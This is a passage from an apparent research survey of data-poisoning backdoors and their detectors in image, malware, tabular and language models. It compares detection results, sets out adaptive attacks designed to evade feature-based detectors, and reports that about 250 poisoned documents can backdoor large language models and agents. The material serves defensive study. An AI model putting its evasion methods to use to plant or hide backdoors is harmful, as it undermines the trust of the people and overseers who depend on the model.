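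They then changed only the source of the features, keeping the checks and the labels the same. The first source was a network trained on the poisoned labels, as in Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE. The second and third were versions of DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. The fourth had the same design as the first but was trained on correct labels. A real defender would not have this fourth network, but comparing it with the first shows whether the network design or the poisoned labels cause the problem.

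The table gives each check's average precision, which is high when poisoned samples are concentrated at the top of the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.03, because 3% of the samples are poisoned.

| Source of the features | Truck to deer: neighbours | Truck to deer: class averages | Dog to cat: neighbours | Dog to cat: class averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
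| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Larger DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Same network, correct labels | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The source of the features mattered far more than the choice of check. A network trained on the poisoned labels learns to place mislabelled dogs among the cats, so its features for those dogs resemble its features for cats. The last row shows that the network itself can separate the dogs from the cats.

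Dey and Islam also deleted the flagged images and retrained. They compared the class-average audit (using the smaller DINOv2) with SPECTRE, which the original FLIP paper recommends. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class because a defender would not know which class to clean.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
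| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, label audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, label audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The attack success rate here covers only images from the source class. A model trained on correct labels already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so roughly 18 percentage points of the dog-to-cat attack's effect remained after the audit.

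SPECTRE does stop the truck-to-deer attack, but to catch 90% of the wrong labels it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the label audit. Many of SPECTRE's mistaken deletions happen because it isn't given the target class. When Dey and Islam gave it the class in the dog-to-cat attack, it found 82.8% of the wrong labels and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images. The audit, without that information, found 90.0% and deleted 2,082.

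Better features do not help every detector. Within the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, Activation Clustering detected poisoned samples with an AUROC of 0.903 using the poisoned network's features, but only 0.122, far worse than chance, using DINOv2 features. Training on the poisoned labels creates the two groups that Activation Clustering relies on. DINOv2 was not trained on those labels, so its features do not show this split.

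The audit removed the truck-to-deer attack but only weakened the other three that Dey and Islam tried, leaving them with success rates of about 24% to 25%. They explain the difference by counting how many images of the source class could be given the target label without most of their neighbours having a different label. The count was zero for trucks labelled as deer, 265 for dogs labelled as cats, and 72 and 82 for the other two attacks. A count of zero may therefore predict that the audit will work, but only one pair of classes supports this. Among the three attacks with counts above zero, a larger count did not mean that more of the attack survived.

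A good detection score could also be misleading. In the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 compared with 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the audit. AUROC is calculated from the whole ranking, including samples ranked too low for a filter to delete.

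The main doubt about these results is whether they would hold for images that DINOv2's features represent less well. Without any training on CIFAR-10, the features are good enough to classify 96.3% of its images correctly by comparing each one with its nearest neighbours. Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or satellite images, where the features might be much less useful. They also used only one dataset, one network design and one working trigger.

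**Natural features as triggers.** *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different label-only attack, GCB. It finds a feature that some training images already share, such as a background colour, and relabels those images as the target class. The images may come from any other class. After deployment, a generative network adds the same kind of feature to an input.

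In their default attack on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues changed the labels of 1% of the images outside the target class (450 images, or 0.9% of the whole set). Clean accuracy fell by less than one point. They then tried to find the wrong labels with CleanLab, a Confident Learning tool that uses a model's predicted probabilities. CleanLab did not isolate the mislabelled images, whose confidence scores matched or exceeded those of many correctly labelled ones. They limit this finding to the model, data and settings they tested.

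Five training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels also failed to stop the attack. These methods are usually built for random errors, but here the wrong labels follow a rule that the model can learn. Of nine other defences, only MSPC reduced the attack success rate below 70% (to 23.9%). MSPC looks for samples whose predictions stay the same when the defender amplifies selected pixels.

These results are consistent with those of Dey and Islam, who tested only FLIP. An image model trained without the labels should still reveal that a picture of a truck labelled "bird" is out of place. Their audit might therefore find GCB's changes too, but neither paper reports that experiment.

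### What each detector needs from the labels

Some detectors work only if the attacker has changed labels. These include Confident Learning, the retraining test in Activation Clustering and both of Dey and Islam's checks. They look for wrong labels, so they miss clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled. Label audits check each image against the other labels, so they also need most of those labels to be correct.

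Few detectors depend on the attacker keeping labels correct. PoisonSpot was designed for attacks that do, but the Checkerboard test does not show whether PoisonSpot would do better on mislabelled samples. Detectors that search the training images for a trigger need altered images, whatever the labels, so they miss attacks that change only labels.

SPECTRE, SCAn, SCR, Neural Cleanse and the part of Beatrix that identifies the target class all depend on the attack having a single target class, or at most a few. Activation Clustering examines each class separately, so in principle it should not need a single target, but it failed on every all-to-all attack that Hou and colleagues tried.

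FLARE works only if the trigger pulls the poisoned samples into a dense cluster, but it does not require changed labels or a single target. Hou and colleagues did not test it on label-only attacks, where no training image contains a trigger.

A defender who does not know the attacker's strategy could run FLARE alongside a label audit. The combination should cover most attacks that change labels, but Checkerboard would probably evade both because its labels are correct and FLARE found none of its poisoned samples.

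## Weak triggers and small numbers of poisoned samples

Checkerboard used a faint pattern and, on CIFAR-10, only 20 poisoned images. Researchers call an attack weak or stealthy if its trigger is faint or it poisons few samples, but feature-based detection depends more directly on how far the trigger moves an image in feature space. A trigger that is hard to see can still cause a large shift, and an attacker can poison many samples without causing a detectable shift.

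Tran and colleagues used a single altered pixel as one of their triggers. When they added car pictures with this trigger to the cat class, the largest singular value of the class's features still rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

The number of poisoned samples is also a poor guide to the size of the shift. Eight of their main set-ups each used 250 poisoned images. In the four where the backdoor worked on more than 97% of triggered images, the filter removed all 250. In the four where it worked on less than 90%, the filter missed between 7 and 57, and it missed the most for the least successful attack. The model had apparently learned these triggers less well, so they produced a smaller shift.

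Poisoning more samples does not guarantee detection either. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a failure on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. The spectral score had an AUROC of 0.545, close to chance, and a safeguard against false alarms stopped the clustering step from flagging anything. If the 10% is a share of the whole training set and the attack had one target, poisoned images would make up about half of the target class and no longer be a minority. That would not explain how Checkerboard avoided detection on ImageNet, where the poisoned images were still a minority.

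### When the filter is guaranteed to work

Tran and colleagues prove a condition that links the size of the shift to the number of poisoned samples. Let D be the distribution of a class's clean features and W the distribution of its poisoned ones, with means μ_D and μ_W. Neither distribution has a variance above σ² in any direction. Poisoned samples make up a share ε of the class, below one half. (In the algorithm, ε was a number of samples.) If

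‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the two groups are "spectrally separable". This means that there is a cut-off distance from the class mean, measured along the direction of greatest variance v, such that less than a share ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie within it.

The proof has four steps. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W, the gap between the means.

1. Few samples lie far from their own group's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, in any direction at most a share σ²/t² of a group lies more than t from its mean. At t = σ/√ε, that share is ε.
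2. A cut-off therefore fits between the groups along any direction in which their means are more than about 2σ/√ε apart. The direction does not have to point straight from one mean to the other, as long as enough of the gap remains when projected onto it.
3. The gap adds variance to the class. The covariance of the mixed class contains the term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ, so the variance in the direction of Δ is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².
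4. The variance along v must be at least as large, because v is the direction of greatest variance. The spread within the two groups can supply at most σ² of it, and the rest has to come from the part of the gap that lies along v. Under the lemma's condition, this gives ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ 4σ²/ε, so the means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v, as the second step requires.

Tran and colleagues state the last bound with a 2 instead of the 4, but their calculation supports the 4. They did not try to optimise the constants, and they ignored a factor of 1 − 2ε, which is close to one only when the poisoned share is small, so the constants are rough in any case.

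Reducing ε makes poisoned samples harder to detect in two ways. Fewer poisoned samples add less variance to the class, so v is less likely to point towards them. The cut-off is also harder to place, because the number of clean samples allowed beyond it shrinks with the number of poisoned ones.

The table applies the lemma to a class with 5,000 clean samples. The last column uses a second version of the lemma, which covers a finite training set instead of ideal distributions. This version replaces the 6 with a 10 and holds with at least 90% probability.

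| Poisoned samples | Share of the class | Gap that guarantees separation | Gap in the finite-sample version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 8.1σ | 10.5σ |
| 250 | 4.8% | 11.2σ | 14.5σ |
| 50 | 1.0% | 24.6σ | 31.8σ |

The finite-sample version of the guarantee also requires the class size n to be at least on the order of (d log n)/ε, where d is the number of features. Since nε is the number of poisoned samples, this means roughly d log n poisoned samples, up to an unknown constant. With 64 features and a class of about 5,000, that comes to around 550. The guarantee may therefore not cover an attack with 50 poisoned samples, however large the gap.

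These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may still work when the gap is smaller. Two attacks for which Tran and colleagues published figures are examples. Adding triggered planes to the bird class moved the class mean by 6.19. The singular values are consistent with 500 added images, which implies a gap of about 68 between the clean and poisoned images. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction, so the gap was roughly 4σ. The same calculation gives 5.6σ for the cars labelled as cats. Both gaps are well below 8.1σ, yet in tests with 500 poisoned images on this network, the filter never missed more than 7.

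One reason is that Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real features probably have thinner tails. Another is that σ² is the variance in the class's most variable direction, while the gap may lie in a direction with less variance.

However, the poison can also lie in a low-variance direction. If ‖Δ‖ is below σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the trigger. That threshold is about 3.5σ for 500 poisoned samples and 10σ for 50. SPECTRE's whitening step addresses this case.

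### When a weaker signal also weakens the attack

An attacker who poisons fewer samples risks a backdoor that does not work. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) measured this for a BadNets-style attack on CIFAR-10 that selects which images to poison. The table gives attack success rates, with the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set.

| Poisoned images | No defence | After Spectral Signatures | After Neural Cleanse |
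|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 91.8% | 18.7% | 23.7% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 93.6% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 96.7% | 23.5% | 28.4% |
| 500 (1%) | 98.4% | 24.2% | 30.6% |

Using 50 poisoned samples instead of 500 did not help the attacker. Slightly less of the attack survived each defence, even though the lemma's guarantee is much weaker for 50 samples. Using fewer samples was not enough to evade SPECTRE either.

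Clean-label attacks weaken faster as the poisoning rate falls. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, two such attacks succeeded only 48.2% and 1.8% of the time when 10% of the target class was poisoned, so the main experiments poisoned 50%. Checkerboard needed only 0.4% of the class on the same dataset, so the poisoning rate below which an attack fails depends heavily on the trigger.

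*CatBack* (2025), which attacks models trained on tabular data such as customer records, found that lower poisoning rates helped it get past Spectral Signatures, which failed in more than 75% of cases overall. But on the smallest dataset, a small trigger combined with few poisoned samples sometimes failed to change the model's prediction. The paper suggests that the randomly chosen samples lay too far from the boundary between the classes for a small change to matter. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard collection of attacks and defences, likewise found that the choice of samples affected attack success more at a 1% poisoning rate than at 10%.

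A defence can also reduce clean accuracy more when the backdoor is weak. The defence in *Decoy Shortcuts* diverts whatever the model learns most easily into a separate branch, which the defender then discards. When only 1% of the data was poisoned, two dirty-label attacks were harder to distinguish from easily learned ordinary features, and clean accuracy after the defence was lower. Khaddaj and colleagues' method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which may not be true of a trigger this weak.

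These experiments suggest that a faint trigger weakens an attack when training does little to make the model rely on it. Correct labels, very few poisoned samples, or natural variation larger than the trigger can each have this effect. When the trigger is the only feature that predicts a wrong label, training can amplify the effect of even a single pixel.

### Effectiveness against detectability

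*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off directly by varying only the trigger's values. Its classifiers decide whether a Windows program is malicious from about 2,400 to 2,600 measured properties of the file. The attacker overwrites a fixed set of these properties in some harmless training files, whose labels stay correct, so that malware with the same values will pass as harmless. The poisoning rate was always 1%, although the paper does not specify whether that is a share of all files or of the harmless ones.

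The defender used Isolation Forest, a general outlier detector, set to discard 2% of the training files. The table shows four of the eight strategies on the EMBER 2018 and EMBER 2024 datasets, when the attacker poisoned harmless files that resembled malware. "Success", measured without filtering, is the share of triggered malware that a clean model detects but the backdoored model passes. "Caught" is the share of poisoned files that the detector removed.

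| Trigger values | 2018: success | 2018: caught | 2024: success | 2024: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Values that each push towards "harmless" | 88.7% | 98.6% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | 86.9% | 0% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Values typical of harmless files | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The first and last rows fit the expected trade-off. Rare values are easy for both the classifier and the outlier detector to pick up. Typical values are harder to detect, but they also give the classifier little to learn from.

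The two middle rows do not fit the pattern. Their success rates on the 2018 data are almost equal, yet the detector caught nearly all the poisoned files in one case and none in the other. It may have caught the files in the first case because values that are individually ordinary can form a combination that no real file has. Another strategy reached 98.9% success on the 2024 data while the detector caught only 10.3% of its files, though its success rate on the 2018 data varied widely between runs. A conspicuous trigger can also be ineffective. When the attacker poisoned harmless files at random, a trigger made of rare values succeeded only 15.7% of the time on the 2024 data, and the detector still caught every poisoned file.

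Two other detectors gave similar rankings. Spectral Signatures caught 59% to 98% of the poisoned files for the two most aggressive strategies and 1% to 10% for two of the subtler ones. But the classifiers were decision-tree models, so the detectors worked on the file properties themselves rather than on learned features in which training could have amplified the trigger. Neural networks may therefore show a different trade-off. Utomo and colleagues also did not build working programs with these triggers or report success rates after filtering.

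### Detection without features

If a weakly learned backdoor leaves little trace in the activations, a defender could instead check whether the behaviour of trusted samples can account for the model's output on a new input, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* does (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). The defender needs the trained model and some clean samples, but not the training data.

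The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, while keeping the model accurate on clean data, and records each sample's loss after every change. If the model classifies two pictures of planes by their wings, a change that disturbs its recognition of wings should raise the loss on both. A triggered picture depends on the trigger instead, so its loss should follow a different course. The basic score of an input x is

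Det(x) = the average, over trusted samples z, of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)).

Here ℓ is the loss, w is the set of altered weights, ŷ is the label the unaltered model gave x, and the correlation is computed across all the alterations. A low score is suspicious.

In theory, a hidden backdoor has to use weight directions that barely affect clean predictions, because otherwise clean accuracy would fall. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. They ranked the directions by how much they affect clean predictions, and found that the first 208 accounted for 90% of the loss gradient on clean images, while it took the first 1,605 to account for the same share on triggered images.

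They compared the method with seven defences from the *BackdoorBench* framework, using its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1) / 2,

where ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate and ΔAcc the fall in clean accuracy. A rating of 0.5 means that the defence had no net effect, and 1 means that it completely stopped an attack that had always worked, at no cost in accuracy.

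| Poisoning rate (whole training set) | Best existing defence | Functional attribution, one input at a time | Functional attribution, all inputs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The last column is an offline version that also compares the test inputs with one another, so that triggered inputs can reveal each other.

Every method did much worse at 0.1%, but we can't tell from the rating how much of the drop is due to poorer detection, because weak attacks lower the rating of every defence. The rating can exceed 0.5 by at most half the original attack success rate, so even a perfect defence would score 0.65 against an attack that works on 30% of triggered inputs. The ratings are also somewhat inflated for the methods that score individual inputs, including functional attribution, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that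 gave each of these methods its highest rating.

Their tests on language models separate the two effects better. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to prompts containing a trigger, and tested detectors at several points during training. After 1,024 training examples, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered prompts, and four feature-based detectors had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.83. After 4,096 examples, the backdoor worked on 98%, and the same detectors had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.97. Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.999 throughout. The evaluation included only triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked, so the feature-based detectors were missing successful attacks.

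The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. It took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 3 milliseconds for STRIP, the best existing defence overall at 5%. On the small language model, it took 12 seconds per prompt. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm what a faster detector has flagged. It also depends on the trusted samples being clean. When 5% of them carried the same trigger, the AUROC in one image test fell from 0.97–1.00 to 0.88–0.93, depending on the version.

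### A constant number in a growing dataset

Attacks on large models can work even when poisoned data makes up a very small share of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

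Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to these results, the required number grows roughly with the log of the log of the dataset size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows.

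Signs of this pattern appeared earlier in models that learn to match images with captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, success stayed high in datasets of up to a million and then declined, so dilution does matter when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples.

The minimum number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using model 161 times to add a hidden action to its normal work. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up nearly half the data. Backdoored models were also more likely to perform the hidden action on ordinary requests when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Only 7 of 27 such models avoided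 it on at least 98% of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), clean examples strengthened the attack. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, a backdoor that made a model answer in German worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were.

Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean data weakened their backdoors and sometimes nearly removed them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that some backdoors survive full post-training on clean data. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and on 92.7% in a 4-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, it still worked occasionally when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned.

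A constant number of poisoned samples is a serious problem for methods that look for a minority cluster. If that number stays fixed while the clean data grow a hundredfold, the gap that the lemma requires grows about tenfold. If the 13-billion-parameter model's training text were a single class containing 250 poisoned documents, the required gap would be about 1,900σ. The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, but extra clean data do not help with the finite-sample version either, because it depends on the number of poisoned samples.

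False alarms also grow with the dataset. That model's training text would fill about 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would discard about 155,000 of them to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. To prevent the attack, it would also have to leave fewer poisoned documents than the attack needs, which is somewhere between 100 and 250.

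## Attackers who design the attack around the detector

The attacks in the previous section mostly evaded detection because they left a weak signal. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack to break its assumptions. For feature-based detectors, the natural assumption to target is latent separability, and how directly an attacker can break it depends on who trains the model.

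### Control over training

Training adjusts a network to minimise a loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. An attacker who runs the training also chooses the loss, so they can add a penalty for any difference between the features of triggered images and those of clean images in the target class. Training then reduces both the prediction errors and the feature difference that the detector relies on.

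Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, cite six attacks of this type and say that such attacks make poisoned and clean samples completely indistinguishable in feature space. Training with the penalty can reduce accuracy on clean images, as it did for the networks that Wang and colleagues used to test FeatureRE.

An attacker who only contributes data cannot add such a penalty, because the defender chooses the loss and trains the network from scratch. The attacker can influence the features only by supplying examples that are hard to fit unless the network mixes the trigger with the rest of the image.

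The warping attack WaNet depends heavily on the attacker controlling the training. Spectral Signatures did not detect its poisoned samples when Nguyen and Tran controlled the training. When Qi and colleagues ran it by poisoning data alone, they had to poison 2% of the whole training set to get a meaningful success rate, and a plot of the features showed the poisoned samples as a separate group.

### Making the trigger compete with the picture

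Qi and colleagues investigated whether an attacker who only poisons data can suppress the separation. They suggest two reasons why it usually appears. The network may respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut, unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary pictures. Either way, a triggered truck labelled "bird" ends up far from the real birds.

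Their attacks counter both tendencies by adding the trigger to some images while keeping the correct labels. The trigger no longer guarantees the target label, so the network also has to use the rest of the image.

These correctly labelled samples also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker trains with weaker versions of the trigger and uses the full trigger only against the deployed model. A test image then carries stronger evidence for the target class than any of the correctly labelled training images. The training triggers also vary from image to image, which scatters the poisoned samples in feature space.

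Qi and colleagues used this plan to build two attacks. Adaptive-Blend mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and Adaptive-Patch uses small patches. They compared these with six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20, a small network. Each attack placed 150 poisoned images (0.3% of the training set) in the target class. The table shows how many of these images each detector removed. It excludes triggered images that kept the labels of other classes.

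| Attack | Success without defence | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by Activation Clustering | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended picture | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Sample-specific (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
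| Sample-specific (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped all six ordinary attacks but neither of the adaptive ones. The ordinary blended attack already evaded Activation Clustering and SCAn, so their failure against Adaptive-Blend is not evidence that the adaptive design works. For blended triggers, that evidence comes from SPECTRE, whose removal rate fell from 96.4% against the ordinary attack to 6.9% against the adaptive one, and from Spectral Signatures, whose rate fell from 53.8% to 13.3%.

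The ordinary blended attack evaded those two detectors only because it used so few samples. When Qi and colleagues ran it with as many triggered samples as Adaptive-Blend used in total, every detector removed at least 67% of them.

The figures are averages over three training runs, and for some of them the results probably varied widely between runs. Activation Clustering, for example, scored 33.3% against the clean-label attack, which is what a detector would score if it caught everything in one run and nothing in the other two.

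The set-up favoured the detectors in two ways. Qi and colleagues gave Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE the number of poisoned samples. They also trained each model with and without random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops, where this affected the result, and reported whichever result was better for the detector, although a real defender would not know which option to choose.

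The adaptive attacks made the features of poisoned and clean samples less distinct, as intended. The silhouette score of the two groups fell from between 0.26 and 0.47 for the ordinary attacks to about 0.1 for the adaptive ones. But when Qi and colleagues used the true list of poisoned samples to find the best dividing plane, the groups still did not overlap completely. They leave open whether an attacker who only poisons data can make the groups identical.

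### The limits of the evasion

Using fewer poisoned samples does not explain the result. When the ordinary blended attack used only 50, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and the attack's success rate after retraining was 8.7%.

Qi and colleagues also tested each part of Adaptive-Blend separately against SPECTRE.

| Version | Success without defence | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
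| Some correct labels, same trigger in training and testing | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Weaker and varied training triggers, no correct labels | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Both | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The correctly labelled samples are the main reason the attack evades detection, but they also lower its success rate. Changing the trigger recovers much of that loss. Even with both, there is still a trade-off between evasion and success. Adding more correctly labelled samples eventually reduced SPECTRE's removal rate to zero, but it also lowered the success rate without any defence, to 56.5% at the highest number tested.

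Tang and colleagues' earlier source-specific attack also includes correctly labelled triggered samples, yet SPECTRE removed at least 90% of its poisoned samples, even when Qi and colleagues gave the attack the varied triggers of Adaptive-Patch. A likely reason is that the source-specific attack follows a simple rule that the trigger works on one class and not on others. In the adaptive attacks, the attacker randomly chooses which triggered images keep their correct labels, so the network has no such rule to learn.

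Adaptive-Blend also works only within a limited range for the number of poisoned samples. With 50 in the target class, it succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 75.1% for Adaptive-Patch. With 1,000, the detectors caught many more of Adaptive-Blend's samples, because the trigger was common enough for the network to learn a strong response to it despite the conflicting labels.

Results on other networks and datasets were less uniform:

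- **VGG-16.** Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the poisoned samples in both adaptive attacks, while the other three detectors removed none.
- **GTSRB.** SPECTRE missed every poisoned sample in Adaptive-Blend, but it also missed every one in three ordinary attacks, so the adaptive design made no difference to it. Adaptive-Patch succeeded only 63.1% of the time, and Spectral Signatures caught 74.4% of its samples at the cost of a quarter of the clean images.
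- **Ten ImageNet classes.** The contrast was as sharp as on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned samples in two ordinary attacks and none in the adaptive ones.

Other defences can still stop an attack that evades feature-based detectors. Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion, cut the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%, about the same as for an ordinary patch. Adaptive-Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image, still succeeded 72.4% of the time after Neural Cleanse was applied. Adding trigger inversion to a feature-based detector would therefore have stopped Adaptive-Patch but not Adaptive-Blend.

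### A conflicting result

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same detectors against attacks with the same names on the same dataset and got very different results. They were studying class imbalance, so they also made versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class is larger than the other nine. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each detector caught. In the last column, the largest class is twice the size of each of the others.

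| Detector and attack | 2022 tests | 2026 tests, equal classes | 2026 tests, mild imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures, Adaptive-Patch | 10.0% | 85.9% | 11.7% |
| Spectral Signatures, Adaptive-Blend | 13.3% | 83.6% | 16.1% |
| Activation Clustering, Adaptive-Patch | 0% | 91.7% | 20.7% |
| Activation Clustering, Adaptive-Blend | 0% | 88.0% | 21.3% |

Lin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. One known difference is that they used PreActResNet-18, which is much larger than ResNet-20. The VGG-16 results suggest that the network matters for Spectral Signatures, but Activation Clustering removed nothing on any of the three networks Qi and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The network alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

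The strength of the attacks may also differ. Lin and colleagues kept only set-ups in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, while the original Adaptive-Blend worked 76.5% of the time. Raising that success rate probably takes more poisoned samples or a stronger trigger, and more poisoned samples make the attack easier to detect. This argument is weaker for Adaptive-Patch, which already worked 97.5% of the time with 150 poisoned samples.

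Lin and colleagues do not state how many samples they poisoned in these tests, but the false-positive rates of Spectral Signatures allow a rough estimate. The method deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples, either from every class or from a single one. If the assumed number was correct, the false-positive rates of 6.7% and 8.2% with equal classes would imply about 240 and 290 poisoned samples if the method cleaned every class, or about 5,000 if it cleaned only one. Both estimates exceed 150. The same calculation for the imbalanced data gives about a quarter as many or fewer, which would help explain why detection collapsed after such a small change in class sizes.

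The number of poisoned samples is therefore the most plausible explanation, though neither paper gives enough detail to confirm it. Class imbalance also seems to weaken these detectors whatever the attack. Spectral Signatures caught 93.1% of ordinary BadNets samples when classes were equal in size, but 55.6% under mild imbalance.

Another disagreement shows that an attack's name does not specify its configuration. The STRIP detector overlays an input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays unusually certain. In Qi and colleagues' tests, it caught 99.9% of Adaptive-Patch inputs at a false-positive rate of 10%. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed the same implementation on the same type of network in *TED-LaST*, but their scores imply that STRIP caught only about 1% at a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

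Trigger strength at test time could explain much of this difference. When Qi and colleagues weakened the trigger, the share that STRIP caught fell as low as 5.3%, but the backdoor then worked on only a quarter of inputs.

### What makes an adaptive test convincing

Papers that propose a defence often include an adaptive attack of their own, but surviving that attack can be weak evidence that the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model, even though the papers proposing those defences had attempted adaptive tests.

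A convincing test has to attack the assumption the defence relies on. If a detector looks for a cluster in feature space, an attack with a less visible trigger may leave the cluster intact, so the detector's success against it would be uninformative. The tester should also measure whether the attack changed the property the detector relies on, as Qi and colleagues did with the silhouette score.

The attack must also work without the defence, on the same kind of network and with the same training. Otherwise, a low success rate after the defence may only mean that the attack never worked. Even in a test that meets both conditions, if the defence stops the attack, this shows only that one attempt failed, whereas a single successful attack is enough to refute a general claim of robustness.

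**Stability under noise.** RPP, the detector that Lin and colleagues propose, assumes that noise barely changes a model's predictions on triggered images. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, adds random noise ε to each image x, and computes

ΔP(x) = the average over ε of max over classes k of |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + ε)|,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. A low score is suspicious, and the defender sets the threshold so that about 5% of a small set of clean images fall below it. With equal classes, RPP caught 92.2% of Adaptive-Patch samples and 89.0% of Adaptive-Blend samples, with false-positive rates of 6.0% and 10.4%.

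Qi and colleagues designed those attacks against other detectors, so Lin and colleagues added two aimed at RPP. The first uses a weaker trigger and a much higher poisoning rate, which keeps the backdoor working more than 90% of the time. RPP caught 99.7% of its poisoned samples when the classes were the same size, but only 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others. The attack works without the defence, as required, but it changes the size of the trigger and may not affect the stability that RPP measures.

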